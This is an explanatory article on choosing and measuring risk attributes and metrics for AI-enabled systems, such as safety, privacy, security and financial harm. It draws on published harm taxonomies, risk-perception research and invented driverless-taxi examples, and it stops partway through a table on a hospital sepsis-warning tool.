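# Risk attributes and risk metrics for AI-enabled systems: how to choose, measure and compare harms to safety, privacy, security, communities and finances

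## What risk attributes and risk metrics are

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and chemical plants, and regulators, insurers and companies now do it for products that contain artificial intelligence. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology emphasise procedures for measuring harm and limits on unacceptable behaviour.

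Risk attributes are the kinds of harm that a risk assessment considers, such as injuries, leaked records, lost savings or a neighbourhood's anger. A risk metric is a quantity or rating scale used to measure how bad one of those kinds of harm is. Assessors choose both before they produce any numbers.

### The basic terms

A driverless taxi service is an example of an AI-enabled system. The system includes each car's cameras and other sensors, a trained model that identifies pedestrians and vehicles, planning software, brakes and steering, as well as the mechanics and remote staff who support the cars. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, similarly draws the boundary around the whole vehicle or traffic system rather than its AI component. A pedestrian detector can contribute to a collision only when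 it is used in a car driving where people cross the street.

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as the car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Harm is the loss that someone then suffers, such as a broken leg. Yu and colleagues define harm as realised damage or injury to people or property, which works for crashes but is too narrow for a service that also films the street and stores its passengers' journeys. Rismani and colleagues define it more widely, as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world, which can include an exposed travel history or a lost job.

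Likelihood is how probable the hazard or the harm is. Analysts express it as a probability between 0 and 1, or as a rate, the expected number of events over some period. Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it. Exposure is the number of people, miles or occasions on which the hazard can act. To combine the three using invented figures, suppose the taxis meet 20 million pedestrians a year, the software misses one in a million, and one miss in ten ends in a collision. That makes 20 misses and 2 collisions a year. If one such collision in twenty kills the pedestrian, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. Doubling the fleet would double expected deaths to 0.2 a year, although each crossing would be no more dangerous than before.

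Risk is commonly stated as an expected toll, which doesn't show how many people are harmed at once. A figure of 0.1 deaths a year fits both a fleet that kills one pedestrian every ten years and a fleet that kills ten people in one day, after a faulty software update, and nobody else in a century. The US National Academies, in *A Risk-Characterization Framework*, written for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn that reporting expected deaths alone will obscure other outcomes that matter to decision-makers.

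Exposure also includes who is exposed. The National Academies committee describes the exposed population with a head count and a list of groups that need special attention, such as children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. A taxi fleet that fails to detect one adult in a million but one wheelchair user in ten thousand has a serious problem despite its good average. Automation can also change who is exposed. Yu and colleagues note that a fully automated vehicle has no operator on board to injure.

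*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which writers on AI often treat as the same thing. In one of its examples, the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. The risk is a judgement of how severe and how likely that harm is. Here the severity is "critical", which covers physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", which ranges from one in a thousand to one in ten. Two systems labelled "occasional" can therefore differ in likelihood by up to a factor of a hundred.

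A threshold is the value of a metric at which a rule or a decision changes. In Khlaaf's example for automated driving, the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The metric is the acceleration forced on other road users, and the threshold is 2 metres per second squared. An automated taxi can break this rule even when it picks the right lane for its turn, as its designers intended.

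### One attribute, several metrics

Safety is a risk attribute. Deaths per year, deaths per mile and injury claims per mile are all metrics of safety. In an invented example, two fleets drive for one year. Fleet A drives 400 million miles, with 4 deaths and 480 injury claims. Fleet B drives 50 million miles, with 1 death and 40 injury claims.

| Metric of safety | Fleet A | Fleet B | Which looks more dangerous |
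|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 4 | 1 | A |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Injury claims per million miles | 1.2 | 0.8 | A |

Fleet A kills more people because it drives eight times as far, but Fleet B kills twice as many per mile. Fleet A also produces more injury claims per mile, which could happen if it worked crowded city streets at low speed while Fleet B ran on fast roads, where crashes are rarer but more severe. All three metrics are valid. A health department that wants to know the total toll needs deaths per year. A passenger choosing between the two services for the same trip would do better with a rate per mile, though that comparison is unreliable if the fleets drive on different roads. Fleet B's death rate is also based on a single death, so one year without any would bring it to zero and reverse the per-mile ranking.

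The National Academies committee deals with part of this problem by recording the number of deaths and the size of the exposed population separately. Readers can use the two numbers to calculate a rate and to see whether a risk is spread across many people or concentrated among a few. For some attributes, the committee asks for several metrics. For illness and injury, it asks for separate counts of people with severe effects, people with milder effects that still need medical care, and people whose quality of life suffers in other ways.

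A better metric cannot make up for a missing attribute. The committee's example is clozapine, a psychiatric drug with a side effect that can kill. Deaths from the side effect can be compared directly with the suicides that the drug should prevent. But clozapine also improves patients' ability to function, which even an accurate count of deaths would not measure. Death counts leave similar gaps for the taxi service. One of the committee's attributes is personal controllability, measured by the percentage of exposed people with enough knowledge and alternatives to reduce their own risk. A passenger who distrusts the cars can take the bus, but a pedestrian on the same street has much less choice. Two fleets with identical death rates could therefore differ on this attribute if one killed mostly passengers and the other mostly pedestrians.

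### Three meanings of "attribute"

The word "attribute" causes more confusion than it should, because three neighbouring fields use it for three different things.

In risk ranking, where people order different kinds of dangers by concern, an attribute is a dimension of a risk. The National Academies committee reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental threats in 1987 on four attributes: cancer, other illness, ecological damage and effects on "welfare". Later rankings used more attributes. RAND's Russell Lundberg (2013), in *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology*, found that participants cared most about physical health and economic damage, but also about psychological harm, disruption to society and government, and environmental damage. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks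 (I)*, complained that attributes had varied widely from one ranking to the next, and they developed a standard method partly in response.

In decision analysis, especially in work that follows Ralph Keeney, an attribute is the measuring scale itself. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) start with clearly stated objectives and then need attributes to measure how each option would affect them. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, likewise define an attribute as a performance indicator attached to an objective. For the taxi service, the objective would be to reduce road deaths, and the attribute would be deaths per 100 million miles.

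In system safety, and in the AI evaluation work that borrows from it, an attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts. Rismani and colleagues use the word this way. How reliably the taxi's software detects pedestrians is an attribute in this sense, even if the car has never left the test track and has harmed nobody.

| Field | Its word for the kind of loss | Its word for the scale | What it might call an "attribute" of the taxi service |
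|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking | Attribute | Metric | Safety |
| Decision analysis | Objective (to reduce the loss) | Attribute | Deaths per 100 million miles |
| System safety and AI evaluation | Harm | Measure (of a property) | Reliability of pedestrian detection |

From here on, "attribute" is used only in its risk-ranking sense, to mean a dimension of a risk that someone cares about. Keeney's attributes are called "metrics", and the observable features of a system are called "properties".

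### Natural, constructed and proxy metrics

Metrics differ in how directly they measure the harm. Franco and Montibeller illustrate the main types with a company choosing a site for a factory in Brazil. Logistics cost has a natural metric, US dollars, which everyone interprets the same way. The supply of skilled labour has no standard unit, so the analysts used a constructed scale of written descriptions, ranging from skilled workers being widely available in the region to the plant having to train every new employee. For the risk that planning permission might not be granted, they used a proxy metric, the number of months the application would take.

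The same types of metric are used for AI. Deaths per year is a natural metric of a taxi fleet's safety. Loss of control has no unit, but a constructed scale can capture it. Researchers ask users to rate, from low to high, how much influence they feel they have over an AI system's results. The HONEST score, the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, is a proxy. As Rismani and colleagues observe, it measures the text, not what readers experience.

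A metric's type depends on the attribute it is used to measure as well as on the number itself. Energy per sample, a metric from the same review, is a computer's power draw divided by the number of items it processes each second. A machine that draws 300 watts and handles 50 images a second uses 6 joules per image. This is a natural metric of energy use but a proxy for damage to the climate, because the damage also depends on how many images people process and how the local power station makes its electricity.

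Franco and Montibeller advise analysts to prefer direct metrics to proxies, and usually natural metrics to constructed ones, where a clear one exists. This is often hard for AI, since a new system may have no record of harm to count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies instead on "key risk indicators", measurements of an AI system's behaviour that serve as indirect evidence of how often something happens in the world. The main kind it considers suitable at present is the benchmark, a standard set of scored test tasks, and it requires the tasks to be demonstrably relevant to the risk in question. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) is more critical of current practice. It argues that safety scores depend on chains of proxies, and it finds places where benchmark designers assume without justification that the chain is valid.

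People who use proxies can also misjudge them. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987), where emissions stood in for the illness they cause, people gave the emissions figure too much weight. A taxi operator could similarly give too much weight to hard braking, which is easy to log and a plausible proxy for near misses. Engineers can reduce hard braking by making the software slower to brake, which improves the figure but leaves pedestrians worse off.

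### From component to harm

Rismani and colleagues connect most of these terms in a chain. A component of the system has a property, which a measure (their word for a metric) quantifies. A criterion sets the threshold beyond which the measured value indicates a hazard, and the hazard can lead to harm. Several of their examples concern loans, and a bank's loan-approval model illustrates the chain clearly.

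In a bank's loan model, the component is the output, a decision to approve or refuse each applicant, and the property is how approvals are distributed across social groups. A common metric for this property is disparate impact, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. If the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from the advantaged group (60%) and 210 of 500 from the disadvantaged group (42%), the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. By the usual rule of thumb, the ratio should be at least 0.80, so the bank fails. It would have needed to approve 30 more applicants from the disadvantaged group to pass. The hazard is an unequal distribution of loans. The harm occurs when someone who could have repaid a loan is refused and has to give up a business or borrow at a worse rate elsewhere. Rismani and colleagues class this as an allocative harm, a loss of resources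 or opportunity, and add that such refusals may also reinforce stereotypes about the group.

The risk attributes belong at the end of this chain, with the applicants' financial loss and whatever their community suffers. Disparate impact is near the beginning, so it is only a loose proxy for financial loss. A second bank that approves 6% of one group and 4.2% of the other would also have a ratio of 0.70. But at the first bank, 18 in every 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group miss a loan they would have had at the other group's approval rate, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 at the second. The first bank could also pass the 80% test by lending to 30 people who cannot repay, which would leave 30 households in debt.

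Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 published measures and found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. For the bank, tracing this link would mean following up with refused applicants to learn how many could have repaid, what they did instead and what it cost them.

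## Drawing up the list of attributes

An analyst can usually start from existing lists of attributes. Governments, universities and research groups have published many lists of the harms that AI can cause, and combining a few of them gives a usable first draft, though it will need more work. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that the UN's advisory board on AI called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", but argues that a clear list of harms is necessary. Assessing a single system, such as a driverless taxi service, is easier because the list only has to cover what that system could do.

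### What the published lists contain

The voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. A short summary, *Guidelines for Managing AI Risk*, gives lost civil liberties as an example of harm to people, and security breaches and financial loss as examples of harm to organisations. "Ecosystems" includes artificial ones, such as global financial networks, as well as natural ones.

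This grouping helps an analyst look beyond the paying customer. NIST points out that an AI system can harm communities that do not use it. People whose street the taxis film all day are one example. But the three groups are too broad to serve as attributes, because harm to people includes both a pedestrian's death and a two-dollar overcharge to a passenger.

Published lists can also change for reasons that have little to do with the harms, which remain whether or not a list mentions them. NIST is revising its framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

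The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts harms by the kind of loss. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists seven types: physical, psychological, reputational, economic (including property), environmental, harm to the public interest, and harm to human and fundamental rights. Type is one of eleven "dimensions of harm" that the OECD drew from more than 30 frameworks and laws. The others include severity, geographic scale, reversibility, and whether the harm happens once or accumulates. Only the types can serve as attributes, because the other dimensions describe a loss already on the list. An analyst who listed "irreversible harm" alongside "physical harm" would count a permanent injury twice.

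The same OECD paper contains a second, shorter list in its definition of an AI incident, which names four kinds of harm: to health, to critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda place damage to a person's reputation under rights, but damage to a company's reputation under property. Violations of intellectual property can go under both. This overlap matters little in a definition, which only has to settle whether an event counts as an incident, but a risk assessment that adds up the entries could count the same harm twice.

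*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead begins by separating tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which generally cannot be observed directly. Its suggested tangible categories cover injuries and threats to safety, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the natural environment. The intangible categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, and violations of privacy, human or civil rights, and democratic norms.

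The distinction between tangible and intangible harms came partly from annotating about 100 incidents, when CSET staff disagreed more often about the intangible ones. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Analysts can expect similar disagreements over the intangible harms on any list, and should define those harms more carefully.

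The fourth list is the *Harm Taxonomy* from the AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs. It has 13 categories, ten of them based on CSET's work. The table below shows where five losses from a taxi service would go in each list.

| Loss | NIST group | CSET suggested category | MIT tracker category | OECD type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian's broken leg | People | Physical health or safety | Physical harm | Physical |
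| A passenger's exposed travel history | People | Privacy | Privacy infringement | Human and fundamental rights |
| A passenger's lasting anxiety after a crash | People | None | Psychological harm | Psychological |
| The taxi company's damaged reputation | Organisations | None | None | Reputational |
| Pollution from generating the fleet's electricity | Ecosystems | Environment | Environmental damage | Environmental |

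The gaps in the CSET column are deliberate. Hoffmann and Frase name psychological and reputational harm as categories users could add, and they expect each organisation to adapt the framework. Their own adaptation, for a public database of AI incidents, leaves out privacy. It records bias, harmful content and rights violations because these come up often in the database, interest policymakers and are relatively easy to judge from the reports. Those criteria make sense for coding news stories, but they are a poor reason to leave privacy out of an assessment of cars that carry cameras.

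CSET's rule for including an incident needs similar caution. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, since the train's AI played no part in it. Someone assessing the whole metro service would have to count it, because maintenance staff are part of the system.

### How the MIT tracker grew, and what it misses

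*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker when it had ten categories. Five covered physical injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five covered toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

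Adding psychological harm fills a gap, since someone humiliated by a fake video may lose no money and suffer no physical injury. Child sexual exploitation and abuse could already be classed as toxic content, so giving it a separate category mainly makes it more visible. The two categories overlap, but this is acceptable in the tracker because its users look at each category separately and one incident can appear in several.

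In the version that Mylius describes, the tool scores each incident by querying Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, twice. In the first query, the model summarises the news reports and identifies the harms in each category. In the second, it rates the severity of those harms from a structured description alone. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary at this stage because it had contributed to wrong classifications.

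Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and that these differences were more common in the qualitative categories. Two points is half the range of the tracker's present five-level scale, which runs from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a low rating may only mean that journalists didn't report any.

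The tracker misses slow, widespread harms because it rates one incident at a time. Suppose driverless taxis take so many trips from 2,000 small firms that each lays off five drivers over three years. That makes 10,000 lost jobs, but no single layoff is likely to enter a database of AI incidents. A more accurate language model would not help, since it would have no incident reports to read. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives labour displacement as an example of this limit.

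The underlying database has other gaps. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of its reports were in English in March 2023, and that it probably over-represents newsworthy harms. An analyst can therefore use the tracker to find categories, but should not drop a category because it has few entries. Employment records from the taxi trade would be a better source on lost jobs.

### Keeping causes off the list

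The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental risks; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

Some of these categories are losses, such as the subdomain "environmental harm", and others are causes of loss, such as "malicious actors" and "lack of capability or robustness". Mylius notes that the domains describe types of risk rather than types of harm, and that they have no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. The tracker therefore needed a separate harm scale.

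Invented figures for one year of a taxi service show how causes and harms fit together:

| Cause | Injuries | Travel histories exposed | Passengers' financial losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software failure | 6 | 500 | $20,000 |
| Attack by outsiders | 2 | 4,000 | $90,000 |
| Staff error | 2 | 500 | $10,000 |
| Total | 10 | 5,000 | $120,000 |

The attributes (safety, privacy and finances) are the columns, and the causes are the rows. Every injury belongs to one row and one column. If the analyst adds "malicious attacks" as an attribute and counts its two victims again, the service appears to have 12 injuries instead of 10. A rival service with 11 injuries, none from attacks, would then look safer even though it injured one more person.

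A list made only of causes, such as misuse and failure, can leave out some harms. Hoffmann and Frase observe that an AI system can harm people while it works as expected and its operators use it as intended. For example, a taxi that films a street as its designers planned involves neither misuse nor failure, so an analyst with only those two headings would have nowhere to record the residents' loss of privacy.

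Causes still belong in the assessment. An analyst who goes through the repository's subdomains and asks how each could injure a passenger or expose a record will probably find hazards that a list of harms would not bring to mind. Causes also matter when choosing a remedy, since better brakes won't prevent a hacker from taking control of a car. The OECD's later reporting form separates causes from harms. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) include one question on how the AI relates to the incident, with answers such as "direct cause", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse", and another on the type of harm.

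### Testing the draft

Once the draft list no longer includes causes, it has to meet four criteria. It should be complete, with a place for every loss that matters, and not redundant, so that no loss counts twice. It should also be short enough to use, and its items should be distinct enough that two people would put the same loss in the same place.

The analyst can check that the list is complete by trying to assign every loss from past incidents with similar systems to an attribute. Hoffmann and Frase include an "Other" category for losses that fit nowhere else. If several losses of the same kind end up there, the list needs a new attribute. Past incidents won't reveal slow harms or new ones, so the analyst should also go through NIST's three groups and ask how the service could harm each.

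Whether categories are distinct depends on how they are defined. Hoffmann and Frase advise users to specify the boundary between each pair of categories and to write down difficult cases. They ask, for example, whether harm to physical health should include a scraped knee. One way to test the definitions is to have two people classify the same 20 incidents separately and compare their answers. If one puts the refusal of a wheelchair user under discrimination and the other puts it under civil rights, the definitions need revising. CSET's staff encountered this overlap and kept discrimination as a separate category because they particularly wanted to study it.

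A longer list takes more work because each attribute needs a metric, data and a judgement of its importance. The work can grow faster than the list. If assessors compare attributes in pairs, *n* attributes require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. The OECD's seven types would need 21 comparisons, and the tracker's 13 categories 78.

One way to shorten a list is to keep the items that most published lists share. Perset and colleagues did this when they designed their reporting form. They began with 88 possible items from four sources and kept the 10 that appeared in at least three. They then added 19 that supplied important information the first 10 had missed. Only seven of the final 29 items are mandatory. There is good reason not to rely on this method alone, because nearly two-thirds of the final items appeared in fewer than three sources, and the method favours harms that people have already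 written about.

For many assessments, a better way to shorten the list is to drop attributes that could not affect the decision. If a city is choosing between two taxi fleets that use the same cars and the same electricity, pollution will not help it choose. The city should include pollution if it is deciding whether to allow driverless taxis at all.

### A leak that counts twice

Redundancy is the easiest of these faults to miss, because each attribute can look reasonable by itself. Suppose analysts score two taxi services on safety and privacy, from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst harm they consider plausible. They weight the two attributes equally and add the scores. Service A has more crashes, while Service B is more likely to leak passengers' travel histories.

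A colleague then proposes adding reputational damage, because a leak could reveal passengers' visits to an addiction clinic. The analysts have no separate evidence about this damage, so they base their scores on the size of the likely leak and get the same scores as for privacy.

| Attribute | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60 | 20 |
| Privacy | 20 | 50 |
| **Total with two attributes** | **80** | **70** |
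| Reputational damage | 20 | 50 |
| **Total with three attributes** | **100** | **120** |

Although nobody has learned anything new about either service, Service B now looks more dangerous than Service A because the leak accounts for two-thirds of the possible points instead of half.

Citron and Solove (2022) include physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms in their typology of privacy harms. If the analysts define privacy that broadly, their privacy score already includes the damage to passengers' reputations, and they should delete the new row for reputation. Alternatively, they can limit privacy to the exposure itself and measure its effects on reputation separately.

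The second option, a separate row for reputational damage, is worthwhile only if that damage can vary while the exposure stays the same. Here it can, because two leaks might each expose 10,000 trips, one mostly to supermarkets and the other mostly to clinics. The analysts would need evidence of the difference, such as the number of passengers whose employers or relatives found out about their trips. Without that evidence, the extra row only repeats the privacy score.

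They also need to specify whose reputation they mean. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) notes that reputational injury may lead to lost business. If the taxi company loses bookings after the leak, the loss may already be counted as financial harm. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) appears to have a similar overlap, listing fines under both economic and legal harm.

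One event can cause two harms that should be counted separately. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and pushed many into debt. It also accused immigrant families disproportionately, because the system treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. Financial loss and differential treatment are separate attributes here, because wrongly accusing the same number of families at random would still have caused the debts, but without the unequal treatment.

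### Whether security is an attribute

Security is the hardest item to place, and the published lists differ on it. The OECD's seven types and the tracker's 13 categories do not include it. NIST includes security breaches among its examples of harm to organisations, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) has a "Privacy & Security" harm category.

The argument for leaving security off the list is that a breach does harm through its consequences, which safety, privacy and finances already cover. An attacker who takes over a taxi's brakes can injure someone, one who copies the travel records violates passengers' privacy, and one who locks the fleet's computers for ransom costs the company money. NIST's glossary of security terms fits this view. It defines impact as the harm that results when someone discloses, alters or destroys information without authority, or when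 information becomes unavailable. NIST's AI framework likewise describes "secure and resilient" as a characteristic of a trustworthy system, which makes security a property in the sense used here.

One reason to list security as a separate attribute is that attacks are hard to predict. Engineers can estimate how often a car fails to detect pedestrians by driving it many times under similar conditions. They cannot estimate next year's attacks in the same way, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. A fleet with a serious unrepaired flaw may have no attacks on record, so its expected injuries and leaks from attacks could look close to zero until someone finds the flaw. One flaw could also affect every car on the same day. An assessor who lists security separately can report such a weakness before it hurts anyone. Some stakeholders may also care about deliberate attacks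 for their own sake, and consider an injury from sabotage worse than the same injury from a worn tyre.

The first argument is stronger when the assessor adds scores together, because adding a security score would count injuries and leaks twice. The second is a good reason to report security, but the assessor can do that without including it in the total. Most assessments should count the consequences of attacks under safety, privacy and finances, and report known weaknesses and the share of harm due to attacks on a separate security line. In the taxi example, the total stays at 10 injuries, and the security line shows managers that attackers caused two of them.

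## Asking the people affected which harms count

A list of harms drawn from published frameworks can leave out losses that matter to the people who would suffer them, because specialists wrote most of those frameworks. For example, according to the National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996), assessments of a proposed radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered health but left out the possible effects, good and bad, on the local economy. They also failed to address many Nevadans' view that it was unfair to single out a state with no nuclear power plants for the whole nation's waste.

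### What people mean by "risk"

Psychologists began to measure such differences in the 1970s with psychometric studies, which use rating scales to find out what makes a hazard seem risky. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues questioned members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefits. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 20 was judged twice as risky or beneficial as the lowest. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable.

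Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much personal skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

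The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. The hazards people dreaded tended to be those they thought were certain to be fatal and could kill many people at once. The researchers called this combination "dread risk". A second group, "unknown risk", combined hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the dread factor also included lack of control and an unequal split of risks and benefits.

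Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The unknown factor had little connection with perceived risk. Experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of deaths a year. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat similar to the technical figures, but their judgements of risk did not closely follow even their own estimates. Opponents of nuclear power, for instance, knew that it had killed few people but feared a future catastrophe.

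In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 83 US residents from more varied backgrounds, and found that the order of perceived risks had hardly changed. Participants rated the risk of nuclear power at 64 and that of motor vehicles at 50, although motor vehicles kill far more people. Dread had more influence than in 1978.

An analyst should not respond by adding all nine scales to the list of attributes. Because the scales overlap, a dreaded hazard would count several times. It is usually better to split an existing attribute where the people affected see an important difference. Suppose the residents of a city say that they want to know separately about deaths among people who never chose to ride in a driverless taxi. These are invented figures for two services with equal mileage:

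| Deaths over five years | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2 | 4 |
| All | 8 | 6 |

Service C kills more people in total, but Service D kills twice as many people who never agreed to take the risk. Splitting the row into voluntary and involuntary deaths still counts each death only once. Whether an involuntary death should weigh more than a voluntary one is a separate decision.

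The psychometric studies cannot show which other harms belong on the list. The researchers chose the nine scales themselves and told participants to think about the risk of dying, so participants had no way to say that a technology might expose their medical records or put them out of work.

### Where AI experts and the public differ

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied the psychometric approach to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a survey comparing 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant read 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. For each statement, they rated how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to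 +100.

On average, the experts rated risk at 19, benefit at 15 and overall value at −4, while the public rated them at 35, −5 and −20. Perceived benefit had 3.2 times as much influence as perceived risk on the experts' overall judgement, compared with about twice as much among the public. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how risky and how useful a system is, but disagree about whether to welcome it.

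The averages hide large differences between statements:

| In ten years, AI… | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 50 | 4 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | 3 | −34 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 | −63 | −47 |
| divides society | 58 | 47 | −78 | −40 |

The public and the experts differ by 47 points in how they rate the risk of driverless cars. They see almost the same risk of job losses, but the public is clearly negative about them while the experts are close to neutral. A panel of experts listing the harms of a driverless taxi service could therefore leave out job losses even if it didn't underestimate how many drivers would lose work. The experts were more worried than the public about surveillance and social division, so an analyst who consulted only the public might give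 those harms too little attention.

Expertise may not explain the whole gap. Brauner and colleagues recruited many of their experts through their own academic networks. The experts were younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 against 51), and 78% of them were men, against 48% of the public. Each statement also received only about 25 ratings from experts and about 230 from the public. A bigger problem for someone drawing up a list of attributes is that a single rating of "risk" does not show which loss a person had in mind. Someone who thinks driverless cars are risky may be worried about crashes, being recorded by cameras, or a relative losing work as a taxi driver.

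### From a worry to an attribute

An analyst has to talk to people to find out which losses they have in mind. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a useful starting point. This safety engineering method begins with losses instead of faulty parts, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI. In STPA, a loss occurs when something violates or disregards what a stakeholder values, so the analyst first lists the stakeholders and their values.

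Customer records will only identify the people who use the system. To find the others, an analyst of a taxi service can check who shares the road with the cars, whose data the service collects and who may lose money. Pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance crews need to use the same roads, the cameras film people on the pavement, and taxi drivers and a bus company may lose fares. The analyst can also end each interview by asking who else the service might affect.

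The interviewer should ask what people fear losing before showing them a draft list. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged how complete a diagram of the reasons a car might not start was. They rated it about as complete when the researchers had deleted half of the causes. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did hardly any better. A resident who sees a list of six harms may likewise approve it without noticing that a seventh is missing. An open question, such as "How could this service harm you or people close to you?", avoids that problem. The interviewer can then prompt with categories. Rismani and colleagues suggest physical and environmental losses, poor performance, and social harms such as lost privacy or unjust treatment.

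People often reply with a cause, a missing safeguard or an opinion of the company. The interviewer can reach the loss by asking what the person would lose if the thing they describe happened. Some invented answers show how this works:

| What the person says | What they would lose | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone could hack the cars." | "One could hit my children." | Safety |
| "There's a camera outside my house all day." | "Strangers could find out who visits me." | Privacy |
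| "My brother drives a taxi." | "He couldn't pay his rent." | Finances |
| "Nobody answers the company's phone." | "I'd be stuck if a car blocked my drive." | Disruption to daily life |

The analyst then merges answers that describe the same loss, but records who would suffer it. A company's lost revenue and a driver's lost wages are both financial harms, but one may rise as the other falls, and a single total would hide this.

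Finally, the analyst takes the draft back to the people interviewed and asks each of them to point to the row that contains their concern. If someone cannot find it, either an attribute is missing or a label is misleading. Rismani and colleagues recommend four to six losses and no more than ten, so some concerns will have to share a row or be dropped. The analyst should record the reason for combining or dropping each concern so that others can challenge the decision.

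### A warning system for preterm infants

One case Rismani and colleagues analyse is a tool that a Dutch hospital is developing to detect late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that preterm infants can catch from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it only when it is well advanced. The tool uses patient data to estimate how likely an infection is before doctors suspect one, and a doctor then decides what to do. During the analysis, the tool ran in the background without affecting care.

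The detailed version of the analysis names five losses and connects them to 13 hazards, which arise when people collect the data, build the model and use it on the ward.

| Loss | A hazard that could lead to it | Hazards connected to it |
|---|---|---|
| Life or health | The doctor diagnoses sepsis too late | 11 |
| Time | The training dataset is too small | 6 |
| Reputation of doctors and hospital | The doctor misunderstands the tool's output | 12 |
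| Patient privacy | The dataset breaks privacy rules | 2 |
| Quality of care and technology | Any of the 13 | 13 |

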